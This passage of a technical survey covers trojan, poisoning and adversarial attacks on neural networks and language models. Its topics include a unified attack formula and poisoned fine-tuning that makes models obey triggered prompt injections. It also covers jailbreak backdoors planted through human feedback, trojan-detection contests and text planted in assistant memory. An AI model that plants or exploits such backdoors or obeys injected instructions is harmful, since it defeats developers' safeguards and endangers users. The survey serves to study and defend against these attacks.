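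The attacker also cannot stop later training rounds from weakening the trojan. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) warns that a lone attacker's trojan may gradually vanish. In tests by Dao and colleagues, the fixed trigger kept working more than half the time for 263 rounds after the attack ended when the server used plain averaging, but for only 6 rounds when it used the median.

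**The training code.** An attacker who controls the training software doesn't need to alter the dataset or the finished checkpoint. *Backdoor Learning* cites an attack that changes how the loss is calculated, which inspecting the data would not reveal. Vassilev and colleagues describe the Dropout Attack, which manipulates the random choices made during training to make the model worse at particular classes. It has no trigger, so it is poisoning but not a trojan. An attacker who controls only the code has to work with the developer's data and architecture.

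**The whole training run.** *Backdoor Learning* considers an outside platform that trains a customer's model. The platform, like the dishonest firm in Gu and colleagues' scenario, can alter the data and the training schedule but not the architecture. The customer can still fine-tune the model afterwards or process images before the model receives them. The effect of these steps depends on whether the attacker planned for them. Li and colleagues designed a dormant trojan that fine-tuning completed, whereas the success of Gloaguen and colleagues' attack depended on which data the user chose for fine-tuning.

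An attacker who can edit a model's checkpoint can set each weight directly. Lazarus changed only a few neurons, and an early bit-flipping attack flipped 84 of the 88 million bits that stored a network. Such precise edits require read access, because the attacker has to find weights that have little effect on ordinary answers. An attacker who can overwrite the file but not read it could still replace it with a different trojaned model, though the operator would be more likely to notice. Neither attacker controls how the surrounding software handles the model's inputs and answers, or whether the operator retrains the model.

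Each of these positions mostly includes the powers of the one before it. *Backdoor Learning* points out that a training platform or a model supplier can also mount any attack open to a dataset supplier. The defender's options shrink in the same order. A developer who suspects a dataset can clean it, but someone who has only downloaded the finished model cannot.

### Control over the input

An attacker who submits an image file chooses every pixel, but not what the software does to the file afterwards. Dao and colleagues found that most of the attacks on federated learning they examined added the trigger after preprocessing, where no outside attacker can reach. One attack allowed pixel values between −2 and 2, although real inputs had to lie between 0 and 1. Its success fell significantly when they corrected this.

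**A sticker seen by a camera.** Here the attacker also loses control of distance, angle and lighting. One remedy, called expectation over transformation, is to design the sticker for many views at once:

choose δ to minimise the average of L(θ, T(x + δ), t) over many transformations T

Each T is a change such as a rotation or a shift in viewpoint. The attacker still cannot control how the car combines what it detects over time, which may be why most stickers failed against commercial cars. Trojan attacks have also used physical triggers, including sunglasses and earrings against face recognition, according to Vassilev and colleagues.

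A chatbot's user can write anything in a message but normally cannot edit the developer's instructions, which the model reads first. Some services return probabilities along with the answer, while others return only the text. This limited access is often enough for an attack to succeed. Nasr and colleagues defeated most of the 12 defences they tested by changing only text.

An attacker may be able to change a document that an assistant reads, since many assistants look up web pages, emails or company files and add them to the model's input. Vassilev and colleagues call the ability to alter such material "resource control", one of four attacker capabilities they list for generative models. The attack works because the model receives instructions and data in the same stream of text. The attacker cannot control whether the assistant opens the document or what the user has asked it to do.

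A document can also carry a trojan's trigger. Hu and colleagues placed their rare string inside short pieces of context, such as log files and chat messages. The string worked far less often than the file path that victims supplied themselves, so the attack did better when the attacker didn't have to plant anything for the agent to read.

An attacker can use the same web page for an adversarial attack or a Trojan attack. The page is an input when an assistant reads it with its weights fixed, and it becomes training data if a crawler collects it for the next model. In systems that learn from their users, a message can be both an input and training data. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, updated itself from its conversations. Users with no special access to the weights poisoned it just by sending messages, and Microsoft took it down within 24 hours.

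### Six positions

One person can hold several of the positions below. A participant in federated learning falls between a data contributor and a trainer. The last column lists what each position alone allows.

| Position | Can change | Can see | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data contributor | Some training examples, sometimes without their labels | Its own examples, and usually no weights | Trojan planted by data poisoning |
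| Trainer | Data, code and weights, but often not the architecture | The weights and the training data | Trojan planted by data or model poisoning |
| Model distributor | The stored weights | The weights, but often not the training data | Trojan planted by model poisoning |
| Hardware supplier | The chip, and the weights if the customer sends them | The weights, if the customer sends them | Trojan split between the model and the chip |
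| User | Their own inputs, and the weights if the operator trains on those inputs or offers fine-tuning | The answers, and the weights if the model is public | Adversarial attack, or data poisoning where the operator trains on user data |
| Third party whose content the model reads | Part of the input | Often nothing, unless the weights are public | Prompt injection, or delivery of the trigger for an existing trojan |

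## One formula for both attacks, and attacks that combine them

Someone who holds two of these positions, such as a trainer who can also alter the finished model's inputs, can divide the work between the weights and the input. Pang, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, wrote one optimisation problem for this attacker. Write θ₀ for the original weights, T for the set of inputs the attacker wants misclassified, and t for the label the attacker wants, which may differ from input to input:

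choose θ, and an altered version x of each x₀ in T, to minimise the average of L(θ, x, t)

subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ ε for every input in T, and

the average of |f(x; θ) − f(x; θ₀)| over a set of other inputs ≤ δ

The limit ε works as it did for adversarial attacks. In earlier formulas δ was the change to the input, but here δ limits how much the model's outputs on other inputs may change.

### The special cases

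If δ = 0, Pang and colleagues treat the weights as fixed, so the attacker can only choose x. With a single target input, this is the ordinary adversarial attack. If ε = 0, x must equal x₀, so the attacker can only change the weights, which is a poisoning attack on an unmodified input. If the attacker must make the same change to every input and wants the same label for all of them, the shared change is a trigger and the attack is a trojan attack.

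| | Input unchanged | Input changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Weights unchanged** | Ordinary use | Adversarial attack |
| **Weights changed** | Poisoning attack on an unmodified input | Trojan attack with an added trigger, and other combined attacks |

In the first special case, the formula gives the adversarial attack only if the attacker also keeps θ equal to θ₀, because δ limits the model's behaviour but not its weights. For example, setting the small classifier's corner weight to −5 changes no answer on any real image, so it satisfies δ = 0 and still plants a trojan.

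The grid also misplaces some trojans. In the file-path attack by Hu and colleagues, the attacker did not alter any input, so the formula puts the attack in the same cell as poisoning without a trigger.

### Fidelity and specificity

Changing the input reduces fidelity, meaning that the input looks less like the original. Changing the weights reduces specificity, meaning that the attack also affects inputs the attacker didn't target. An attacker has to reduce at least one of them to change the model's answer.

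The small classifier shows the attacker's trade-off. Suppose the averages of the two halves of the image always add to 1, and all the pixels in each half are equal. The first average then determines the score, and every image with a first average above 0.5 is a stop sign. The attacker wants to change the classifier's label for the stop sign whose first average is 0.56.

- Changing only the input takes a shift of just over 0.06 per pixel.
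- Changing only the weights, by a gradient step just large enough to flip this image, moves the boundary from 0.50 to 0.56. Every stop sign between those values then gets the wrong label.
- Shifting the pixels by 0.03 and changing the weights to do the rest moves the boundary only to 0.53.

If stop signs are spread evenly over this range, half the fidelity loss removes half the specificity loss. Pang and colleagues found that in deep networks, the same fidelity loss removes much more of the specificity loss.

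### The experiments

They attacked classifiers for four image datasets, using 1,000 test images from each as targets and the rest to measure side effects. The attack alternated between changing the image with projected gradient descent and retraining the network on its original training data mixed with copies of the altered image. It usually took fewer than 20 rounds.

The table gives the original networks' accuracy and the average accuracy lost when the attacker changed the weights but not the image until the network gave the wrong label with 90% confidence.

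| Images | Original accuracy | Accuracy lost by changing only the weights |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object) | 95.23% | 0.12% |
| 20 ImageNet categories | 94.56% | 3.83% |
| Skin lesions (seven diseases) | 88.18% | 1.62% |
| Traffic signs (43 types) | 99.12% | 0.27% |

Pang and colleagues then rescaled both losses so that a fidelity loss of 1 is the image change required when the weights stay fixed, and a specificity loss of 1 is the damage when the image stays fixed. On traffic signs, raising the fidelity loss from 0 to 0.05 cut the specificity loss by more than 0.48. On CIFAR-10, raising the specificity loss from 0 to 0.1 cut the fidelity loss by 0.37. They call this the leverage effect. The rescaling makes some of the reductions look larger than they are. On traffic signs, the attack roughly halved a specificity loss of 0.27%, which few users would notice anyway.

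The paper also reports an amplification effect, in which changing the image and the weights together achieves more than either change can alone. On skin lesion images, the average confidence in the attacker's label was about 0.25 when only the image was changed (fidelity loss 0.2), about 0.4 when only the weights were changed (specificity loss 0.2), and above 0.8 with both changes.

A combined confidence above 0.65, the sum of 0.25 and 0.4, does not prove that the changes reinforce each other, because confidence is not a linear measure. Suppose a two-label classifier initially gives the attacker's label a probability of 2%. A change that alone raises it to 25% adds about 2.8 to the score, and one that alone raises it to 40% adds about 3.5. Together, they would raise it to about 92% even without any interaction. The leverage results are better evidence because they hold the confidence fixed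 and compare what the attacker must sacrifice to reach it.

### Why a small change to the image saves so much

Pang and colleagues explain the leverage effect with geometry. Suppose the target image lies at a distance h from the boundary between two labels. An attacker who changes only the weights has to move the boundary to reach the image. In a deep network the boundary can bend, so the attacker can make a bulge of height h and leave the rest of the boundary in place. Every input inside the bulge gets the wrong label. If the attacker also moves the image a fraction z of the way to the boundary, the bulge only needs a height of (1 − z)h.

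A lower bulge is also narrower, in every direction at once. Pang and colleagues model it as a slice cut off a sphere in d dimensions, where d is the number of values in the input, and assume that inputs are spread evenly inside it. For a shallow slice, the specificity loss that remains is approximately:

remaining specificity loss ≈ (1 − z)^((d + 1)/2)

With d = 1, the exchange is even, as in the small classifier. With d = 50, the value in the paper's illustration, moving the image a tenth of the way leaves only about 7% of the side effects. The paper proves that in this model the percentage reduction in side effects is always greater than the percentage of the way the image moves.

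The model explains the direction of the effect better than its size. The traffic-sign result fits a d of about 25, but the images contain thousands of pixel values, and with d that large the formula predicts almost no side effects. The assumption of evenly spread inputs also fails for a well-chosen trigger such as the small classifier's lit corner, which does not reduce specificity.

### Adversarial retraining

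Adversarial training is a natural defense against altered inputs, so Pang and colleagues retrained their poisoned networks on adversarial examples. This made the networks much more robust to new adversarial attacks, but the images prepared along with the poisoned weights often still fooled them. On images of skin lesions, projected gradient descent succeeded less than 40% of the time, even when it could change each pixel by up to 0.03. The images prepared with the weights succeeded nearly 80% of the time with changes of at most 0.001.

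The retraining may have been too weak. According to *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (2022), adversarial training made trojans more successful as the limit on pixel changes rose to 12/255, but less successful once the limit passed 16/255. Pang and colleagues set the limit at 0.03, or about 8/255.

### Designing the trigger and the weights together

The 2018 attack by Liu, Ma and colleagues computed a trigger to activate chosen neurons and then retrained the network. Retraining could change which neurons the trigger activated, so the trigger might no longer suit the new weights. Pang and colleagues started from the same attack but alternated between updating the trigger and updating the weights. This raised the attack success rate on traffic signs by 39 percentage points at one setting of trigger size and transparency. Both versions in this comparison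 used the original training data, which the 2018 attacker did not need.

Later attacks use the same dependence in different orders:

- **Both in turn.** *TrojanTO* (2025) applies the method of Pang and colleagues to models that choose sequences of actions. It alternates for the first half of the training budget and then updates only the weights.
- **Trigger first.** *TooBad* (2026) attacks diffusion models, which generate images from random noise. The attacker searches for a pattern in the noise that already pushes the clean model towards the attacker's image. Training then has less to change, so the attack needs less poisoned data and about a tenth of the time to plant the trojan.
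- **Weights first.** In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), the attacker alters the weights to respond to a particular direction in the activations of one layer. A search on the altered model then finds a faint change to the input that produces that direction.

In all three cases, as in the 2018 attack, the attacker finds the trigger with the same kind of calculation used in an adversarial attack. An attacker's use of gradients with respect to the input therefore does not show that the weights are clean.

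### Poisoning with no trigger

The remaining cell of the grid, with changed weights and an unchanged input, contains targeted poisoning. The attacker wants the model to mislabel one particular input and cannot touch that input. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, write the problem in two levels:

choose the poisoned examples to minimise L(θ\*, x₀, t), where θ\* are the weights that training on the clean and poisoned examples produces

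In one attack, the attacker knows the training data, the architecture and the training method, and makes imperceptible changes to 1% of the training images without altering their labels. On 100 CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes, with each of the nine wrong labels as a target, the attack succeeded 78.94% of the time on average. Success varied widely between combinations of image and label. About 59% of the combinations succeeded in all eight trials, and about 17% succeeded in fewer than 40% of them.

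The attack worked best on images that the network found hard to classify. Xu and colleagues trained 100 clean networks and recorded how often each image was labelled correctly during training. Among aeroplanes, the attack succeeded 93.83% of the time on the images labelled correctly least often and 47.28% on those labelled correctly most often. This measure did not predict success on a set of images with 200 categories, where the networks had too few examples of each category to learn well.

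Xu and colleagues also define a "poisoning distance", the size of the smallest single gradient step on the weights that makes the model give the input the attacker's label. It is the counterpart of the fast gradient sign method, which changes the pixels instead. In the small classifier, the stop sign that scores 0.6 flips with a step size of about 0.037, and the clearer one that scores 1.0 needs about 0.053. An adversarial attack needs pixel changes of 0.06 and 0.10 for the same two signs. The clearer sign is harder to flip with either attack because it is further from the boundary.

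A trojan attacker is much less dependent on the image, since a corner weight of −5 flips the model's answer on every stop sign. Xu and colleagues leave trojans out of their study because the difficulty of a trojan attack depends largely on the trigger. Without a trigger, each extra image the attacker targets makes the attack harder. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) describes altering a model's weights so that it gives a different answer for a chosen image on particular hardware. The attack succeeded more than half the time with up to four chosen images and became ineffective beyond that, because the attacker has to move the decision boundary near each image without spoiling the model's other answers.

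### Attacks that need both changes

Liu, Khalil and colleagues (2021) designed AdvTrojan, a trojan whose trigger has no visible effect on its own but makes the classifier vulnerable to adversarial changes it would otherwise resist (*A Synergetic Attack against Neural Network Classifiers combining Backdoor and Adversarial Examples*).

A corner weight of −0.5 gives a simple example of a combined attack. The stop sign that scores 0.6 falls to 0.1 if someone lights its corner, and to 0.3 if someone shifts its ordinary pixels by 0.03. In either case the classifier still labels it a stop sign. If someone makes both changes, the score falls to −0.2 and the classifier labels it a speed-limit sign.

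AdvTrojan does something similar in a deep network. The attacker starts with an ordinary classifier, which is vulnerable to adversarial examples, and records its outputs on images with the trigger, both with and without an adversarial change. These images and outputs become poisoned training data. The rest of the training is adversarial training on images without the trigger. The finished network resists adversarial changes when the trigger is absent, but has the same weakness as the ordinary classifier when the trigger is present.

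The table gives the share of images that the finished network labelled correctly. For the third column, the researchers put the trigger in a random place, where it should not work.

| Images | Clean | Adversarial change, misplaced trigger | Adversarial change and trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.07% | 90.79% | 1.27% |
| Clothing | 82.13% | 69.80% | 2.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.29% | 39.82% | 0.27% |

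On CIFAR-10, the adversarial change cut accuracy from 89% to 40% without a working trigger, so Liu, Khalil and colleagues go too far in saying that the network errs if and only if both changes are present. However, an adversarially trained network with no Trojan did about as badly, so a tester would see nothing unusual. The researchers call this "fake robustness". The attacker can also compute the adversarial change without the finished network. When the trigger was present, changes computed on a separately trained classifier left 1.37% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly labelled.

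Making the network output a particular wrong label was harder than causing just any error. On CIFAR-10, the attack produced the chosen label 52% to 87% of the time, depending on the label. On digits, it did so 10% to 72% of the time.

The second condition can also be the way the operator runs the model. In *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?* (2026), the trojan activates only if the input contains a trigger and the operator runs the model with a particular speed optimisation, such as storing its weights as 8-bit integers. A user who tests the model before switching on the optimisation sees normal answers even when the input contains the trigger.

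### Trojans that help prompt injections

In a language model, the change to the input can be a prompt injection. Developers now train models to follow the user's instructions and ignore instructions in the documents they read. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, tested whether a trojan could undo this training. They poisoned 2% of 100,000 fine-tuning examples so that the model would obey any instruction enclosed by a trigger phrase. The poisoned examples contained only harmless instructions, because the attacker can write a harmful one later and put it on a web page.

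They then applied the defensive training to three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. In a test that told the model to output a phishing address, the strongest defence reduced the success rate of every ordinary injection to 0.4% or less. With the trigger around the instruction, the success rate was about 98% on all three models. General test scores fell by at most 0.5%. When the instruction asked for an advertisement instead, the same defence halved the success rate on one model.

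The result depended on how much data the attacker could poison. With 0.1% of the examples poisoned, or about 100 examples, the trojan worked about 70% of the time on one model without the defensive training and about 7% of the time after a weaker form of that training. A trojan planted with the small number of documents that Souly and colleagues needed for simple behaviours may not survive this defence.

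An attacker can also poison training data to make a model more vulnerable to prompt injections in general, with no fixed trigger. In *Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2024) took the data used to train a model to follow human preferences and added poisoned examples equal to 10% of it. In these examples, the preferred answer followed an instruction injected into the prompt. The success rate of a standard injection against an 8-billion-weight model rose by 33 percentage points on average. Shao and colleagues say this is not a conventional backdoor, since the model has learned to respond to the general form of an injection and not to a particular phrase.

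### Aims and access

The formula covers all these attacks because it describes what the attacker wants. Pang and colleagues state that it makes no assumptions about the attacker's capabilities or resources. The person with the sticker and the dishonest firm can therefore have the same objective, getting a stop sign misread, even though their capabilities differ.

In the formula, δ and ε measure how much disturbance an attacker is willing to cause. An attacker who has only a sticker cannot change the weights, even if doing so would preserve more fidelity. Only an attacker with write access to both the weights and the input can use the leverage effect.

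The formula lets the attacker pick the weights θ directly, whereas Xu and colleagues' attacker picks training examples and has to accept whatever weights the developer's training produces. Pang and colleagues assume the attacker can see the weights and leave the black-box case for later work.

The formula also leaves out the order of moves, because the attacker chooses x and θ in one calculation and the developer cannot retrain the model between the two choices.

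Wu (2026), in *Towards a Data-Parameter Correspondence for LLMs*, attempts a broader unification by treating changes to data and changes to weights as two descriptions of the same mathematical object. He argues that poisoned data and trojans in the weights amplify each other. He presents the theory as preliminary and still sorts the operations by whether they happen in training, after training or at inference.

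The two parts of a combined attack can come from different people. In the attack by Shao and colleagues, one person could poison the preference data, and another, unaware of this, could later put an ordinary injection on a web page. The injection would be more likely to work because the poisoning changed the model's weights.

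## Was the failure planted or found?

Suppose two classifiers misread every stop sign that carries a certain yellow sticker. One attacker downloaded the first classifier's finished weights and searched for a sticker that would fool it. Another attacker chose the sticker first, then poisoned the second classifier's training data so that it would learn to misread signs with that sticker. An investigator has both sets of weights and a photograph of the stickered sign, but doesn't know whether either classifier's training data was poisoned.

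Running the classifiers doesn't show whether the failure was planted or found, because both give the same wrong answer. Reading the weights may not show it either. An attacker might set the small classifier's corner weight to −5. Training could also lower it to −5 without any interference if the developer photographed the speed-limit signs with a camera whose corner pixel was stuck on, because a lit corner would then predict "speed-limit sign" in the training data. The two classifiers might have the same 101 weights. Lighting the corner pixel would set off a trojan in the first and be an adversarial attack on the second, and the only difference would be how the weights got their values.

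### The counterfactual test

One way to ask about that history is to ask whether the input would also work on weights produced without the attacker. The reasoning is:

1. A trojan attacker changes the weights, and the trigger works because of that change.
2. An adversarial attacker has no influence on the weights.
3. If we removed the attacker's influence on the weights, a trojan's trigger would therefore stop working and an adversarial input would still work.

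A sticker can also cause some errors just by covering part of a sign, so it is better to compare rates than to ask for a yes or no:

planted effect = (attack success rate on the suspect weights) − (average attack success rate on weights produced without the attacker)

In the small classifier, lighting the corner flips the classification of every stop sign when the corner weight is −5 and of none when it is the untampered 0. The planted effect is the difference between these flip rates, 100 percentage points. The adversarial pattern of 0.07 shifts works equally well on both sets of weights, so its planted effect is zero.

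There is no single set of "weights produced without the attacker". Training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data give different networks, even without an attacker. An adversarial input fitted to one network often fails on another, as Szegedy and colleagues found with their digit classifiers. An investigator who retrains the classifier and finds that the sticker no longer works has therefore learned little about whether the failure was planted. If the sticker still works, that is much stronger evidence that the failure was found, because an arbitrarily chosen trigger would not be expected to work on weights trained without the attacker.

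An investigator could tell whether the sticker exploits a planted backdoor by retraining the model with the same random numbers, leaving out only the attacker's contribution. If there was no such contribution, retraining would reproduce the released weights and the sticker would still work. But the investigator would need the developer's records, and the random numbers might themselves be the attack. According to *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor by manipulating the randomness, even if someone verifies that the training followed the prescribed algorithm. The paper also describes backdoors that only the holder of a secret key can use, whereas anyone might find a natural adversarial example.

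*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* notes that the proofs that backdoors can be undetectable cover particular kinds of network and assume the attacker constructs the weights. For attackers who can only poison the data, it cites a contrary argument that if training can learn a trigger from examples, a defender with the weights can reconstruct it.

Clean data can also contain the correlation that the attacker wants, as with the stuck pixel. The test then correctly shows that the attacker's influence wasn't needed, even if an attacker also added poisoned examples, because it measures the effect of the attacker's change and doesn't measure intent.

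Often the attacker only strengthens an existing weakness, so the trigger is partly found and partly planted. In the federated learning experiments by Dao and colleagues, the optimised trigger already worked on some images before any poisoning. In their 2018 attack, Liu, Ma and colleagues also computed the trigger from the trained model before changing any weights.

An approximate version of the test already works on small language models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* compares a suspect model with the model it was fine-tuned from and with a few clean fine-tunes of the same base. For each token, the method measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the weights that respond to it, which doesn't require running the suspect model. The clean fine-tunes are needed as a baseline because even two unrelated ones ranked the tokens similarly, with a correlation of 0.78. When scores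 were measured relative to that baseline, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary trojans. However, an attacker who knew the measure could train the model to keep it low, and the trojan still worked every time.

### Universal patterns and natural triggers

Universal adversarial patterns, which work much like triggers, can mislead the counterfactual test. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a pattern on the network VGG-19 that also worked on five other networks, but its fooling rate was 4 to 24 points lower on them. Nobody had planted anything in any of these networks, yet an investigator who tested VGG-19 using one of the five as the honest comparison would mistake that difference for a planted effect. A modest positive result is therefore weak evidence of tampering when the comparison network has a different architecture.

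In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 normally trained models from the internet for triggers of the same forms as those in 20 published trojan attacks. They found 315 of these "natural backdoors", with at least one in every model. In one image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture produced the chosen label for 93.82% of 50,000 photographs. A planted patch used for comparison covered 4.6%. In a classifier of film reviews, adding one ordinary word reversed the classification of 90% of the test reviews.

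Their definition of a backdoor has four conditions:

- The model is accurate on ordinary inputs.
- The trigger makes it give the target label.
- The same trigger works on most inputs of the class under attack.
- A person would still classify the altered input as before.

How the weakness arose does not matter, just as a security hole in software is a hole whether or not a programmer put it there on purpose. Tao and colleagues separate natural backdoors from universal patterns, which have to be faint and have no particular target label. But their attacker has a finished clean model and a few sample inputs, just as a white-box adversarial attacker does, so using a natural backdoor is an adversarial attack under this report's definitions.

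Tao and colleagues' definition suits a buyer deciding whether a model is safe to use, who has the same problem whether the failure was planted or found. It is less useful for establishing whether a supplier tampered with the model.

Natural triggers may also be weaker than planted ones. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on TrojAI, a trojan-detection programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. The researchers searched for small patches that would make clean and trojaned traffic-sign classifiers misread a sign, and sometimes rediscovered the planted trigger. Some patches on trojaned models worked more than 80% of the time. Where the trojan also targeted the sign under attack, 73% of these patches produced the label the trojan's author had chosen. Most looked like the original trigger.

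After the researchers set aside the rediscovered triggers, clean and trojaned models gave similar results. The researchers reported no small patch that worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost every time. Tao and colleagues reported a higher success rate, 93.82%, but they were looking for the weakest points of undefended models. The TrojAI models had received varying amounts of adversarial training, and the researchers picked the sign to attack at random.

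The rediscovered triggers show that the same trigger can be both planted and found. If one person plants a trigger and a stranger who knows nothing about it finds the same pattern by search, the planter has carried out a trojan attack. The stranger, who can change only the input, has carried out an adversarial attack on a model that happens to contain a trojan. By the counterfactual test, the planter caused the weakness, no matter who uses it.

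### When the trigger is an ordinary feature

Reese and colleagues give an example of a natural weakness that an adversary could exploit. A classifier of aerial photographs might learn that schools tend to have football pitches and military bases don't. An army could then build a pitch on its base so that the classifier labels the base a school. The pitch would work much like a trigger, although nobody had tampered with the model.

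In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue that a planted trigger generally can't be distinguished from features that occur naturally in the data. They treat a trigger as a feature, meaning any property that an image either has or lacks, such as containing cat ears or a red square. A data set contains many features that predict labels, and without a formal description of how natural images are distributed, which nobody has, there is no way to tell which feature the attacker added.

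Two cases show the difference between a planted failure and a found one. In the first, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats and kept the correct label, "cat". The trained classifier was then more likely to predict "cat" whenever they put a hat on something else. In the second, they changed no training data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph was enough to make an ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball".

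The counterfactual test separates the cases. In a model trained without the pasted hats, a hat should lose most of its effect, unless the original data already linked hats with cats. The tennis ball works on weights that no attacker influenced. But to run the test on the hats, an investigator must know which photographs to remove, and Khaddaj and colleagues say this cannot be learned from the data alone. Their argument limits what an investigator can prove, but pasted hats still differ from real ones.

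They conclude that every defence needs some assumption, and they propose that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. To measure strength, they define:

g(k) = the average output, on an image with the feature, of networks trained on exactly k other images with it

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

The output is a score for how strongly the network favours an image's training label, which for a poisoned image is the attacker's label. Let g(k) be this score for networks trained on k examples of a feature. A feature is strong if one more example of it changes the score a lot. For a trigger that works, g should be much higher with all the poisoned images than with none. This comparison is close to the counterfactual test, since g(0) describes networks that never trained on the trigger.

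To illustrate the definitions, the researchers trained 100,000 networks on random halves of a data set in which 1% of the images carried a red square. Their practical detector uses an approximation that needs less computation and removes the examples with the strongest feature. It worked in a range of settings.

A natural feature can also be strong. Khaddaj and colleagues note that adding one more picture of a rare dog breed quickly improves accuracy on that breed. They argue that a natural feature stronger than the planted trigger would itself make a better trigger, so a defender has no reason to prefer removing the planted one. That is reasonable for a defender who wants a safe model, but removing the examples with the natural feature also keeps the model from learning something it was supposed to learn.

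### A backdoor that nobody installed

"Backdoor-as-a-Service", the technique in *Everyone's a little bit racist*, takes the word "backdoor" furthest from its usual meaning. The attacker can only submit inputs and read the answers, and cannot influence training, see inside the model or watch other people use it. The attacker runs an automated search for a change to the input that makes the answers differ between two groups the attacker wants to tell apart. A program that applies this change and interprets the answers then acts as a new classifier. The researchers turned a classifier of handwritten digits into a recogniser of one letter, and a commercial filter for sexual images into a classifier of faces by demographic group.

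They call this a backdoor because the model already contains a hidden ability that the attacker "activates". A classifier trained for one purpose often picks up information about other properties of its inputs. But the weights are the ones the developer produced, so the attacker has planted nothing. Under the definitions here, this is a black-box adversarial attack.

Its aim also differs from that of the attacks covered so far. The attacker wants to use somebody else's model for free and leave the owner responsible for what it does, so there may be no victim who receives a wrong answer. The paper names a more similar attack, adversarial reprogramming, in which researchers made a photo classifier read digits by adding one fixed pattern to every input.

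### Strings planted in language models

The stop-sign puzzle also arises with chatbots. When a string of text makes a model comply with harmful requests, an attacker may have planted that string or found it by search.

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, planted a backdoor through human feedback. In this kind of training, people compare pairs of answers, a "reward model" learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developer trains the chatbot to score well with the reward model. The attacker is one of the people comparing answers, who adds a secret word to harmful requests and marks the harmful answer as the better one.

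Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons cut the reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer answer from 75% to 44% when the secret word was present. Accuracy on ordinary requests stayed about the same. Getting the trojan into the finished chatbot took about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100 in the data set. A smaller share was enough if the attacker poisoned only one harmful topic or the developer trained for longer.

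The planted word then worked on harmful requests that were not in the training data, and the attacker didn't have to search for it. A single token could serve as the trigger. Searching for a string can take hundreds of thousands of queries but requires no influence over training. Rando and Tramèr also cite work in which strings found on public models worked on commercial ones. This suggests an easy version of the counterfactual test, which is to try the string on an unrelated company's model. If it works there, it was probably not planted. If it fails, it may have been planted, or found by a search that fitted it too closely to one model.

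### The Trojan Detection Challenge

A 2023 contest tested whether people could recover planted strings. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in each of two language models, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion weights, using ten triggers for each of 100 target texts. Competitors received the weights, the target texts and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find triggers for the other 80. A search could succeed in two ways, by finding any input that produced the target text or by finding one that the organisers had planted.

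*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that, on the smaller model, the winning team scored 0.987 out of 1 for producing the target texts but only 0.167 for similarity to the planted triggers. Randomly chosen sentences similar to the known triggers would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17, because some words match by chance.

*Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024), written by the winning team, reports that nobody identified the intended triggers. One reason is that the planted triggers weren't the most effective inputs. When the team started a search from a planted trigger, the search usually moved to a nearby string that worked better. Only about a third of the planted triggers were already the best among nearby strings, and in an earlier version of the model only 5.5% were. A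 search for the most effective input will therefore usually not end at the planted trigger.

These other inputs, which Maloyan and colleagues call "unintended triggers", are hard to classify as planted or found. Some might have worked on the original model too, which would make them ordinary adversarial inputs. Others might work only because planting the trojan changed the weights. As a sign of this, the team found that a search for one target text went much faster when it started from a trigger for an unrelated text, sometimes taking one to three steps. An input of this second kind is a side effect that the attacker did not choose and may not know about. Competitors had the original weights, so they could have separated the two groups by running the found strings on the original model.

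In the doctoral thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) repeats the contest's figures and suggests that the gap between finding a working input and finding the planted one grows with model size, though this is still a hypothesis.

Searchers did better in the closest later contest. Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Report*, planted a different jailbreak string in each of five copies of a chatbot with 7 billion weights. They poisoned 25% of the feedback data, which makes a strong trojan. Twelve teams submitted strings, and a reward model scored the chatbots' answers, with lower scores meaning more harm. The total over the five chatbots was 12.0 with no string, −37.7 with the planted strings and −33.4 with the best team's strings.

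One team recovered one planted string exactly and a second except for its final punctuation mark. On the model with the exactly recovered string, the winning team submitted a string that shared no token with the planted one and did more harm, scoring −7.1 against −5.2. One other team's string also did more harm than the planted one on that model, but no submission did so on the other four models.

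The two best teams both compared the five models with each other, looking for the tokens whose internal representations differed most. This was in effect a counterfactual test, because each model served as a version of the others without their particular trojans. Rando and colleagues point out that a real investigator is unlikely to have such a set of models. The competitors also had hints, including that some strings were readable English.

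Researchers disagree about whether planted behaviour in trojaned language models uses separate internal mechanisms. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined a model with 8 billion weights, whose developers had planted a harmless trigger that switches it from English to French. The paper found that the trigger's signal travels separately from the model's ordinary handling of languages. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), which studied the same family of models, warns that planted triggers may instead work through the normal mechanisms, in which case an investigator who looks for unusual internal activity could miss them.

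### Text planted in memory and documents

Some assistants save notes about a user and read them again in later conversations, and many consult a company's stored documents. An attacker who gets text into either place has planted an attack without changing the model's weights. The text can sit unused for months, and it may include an instruction to act only when a certain subject comes up.

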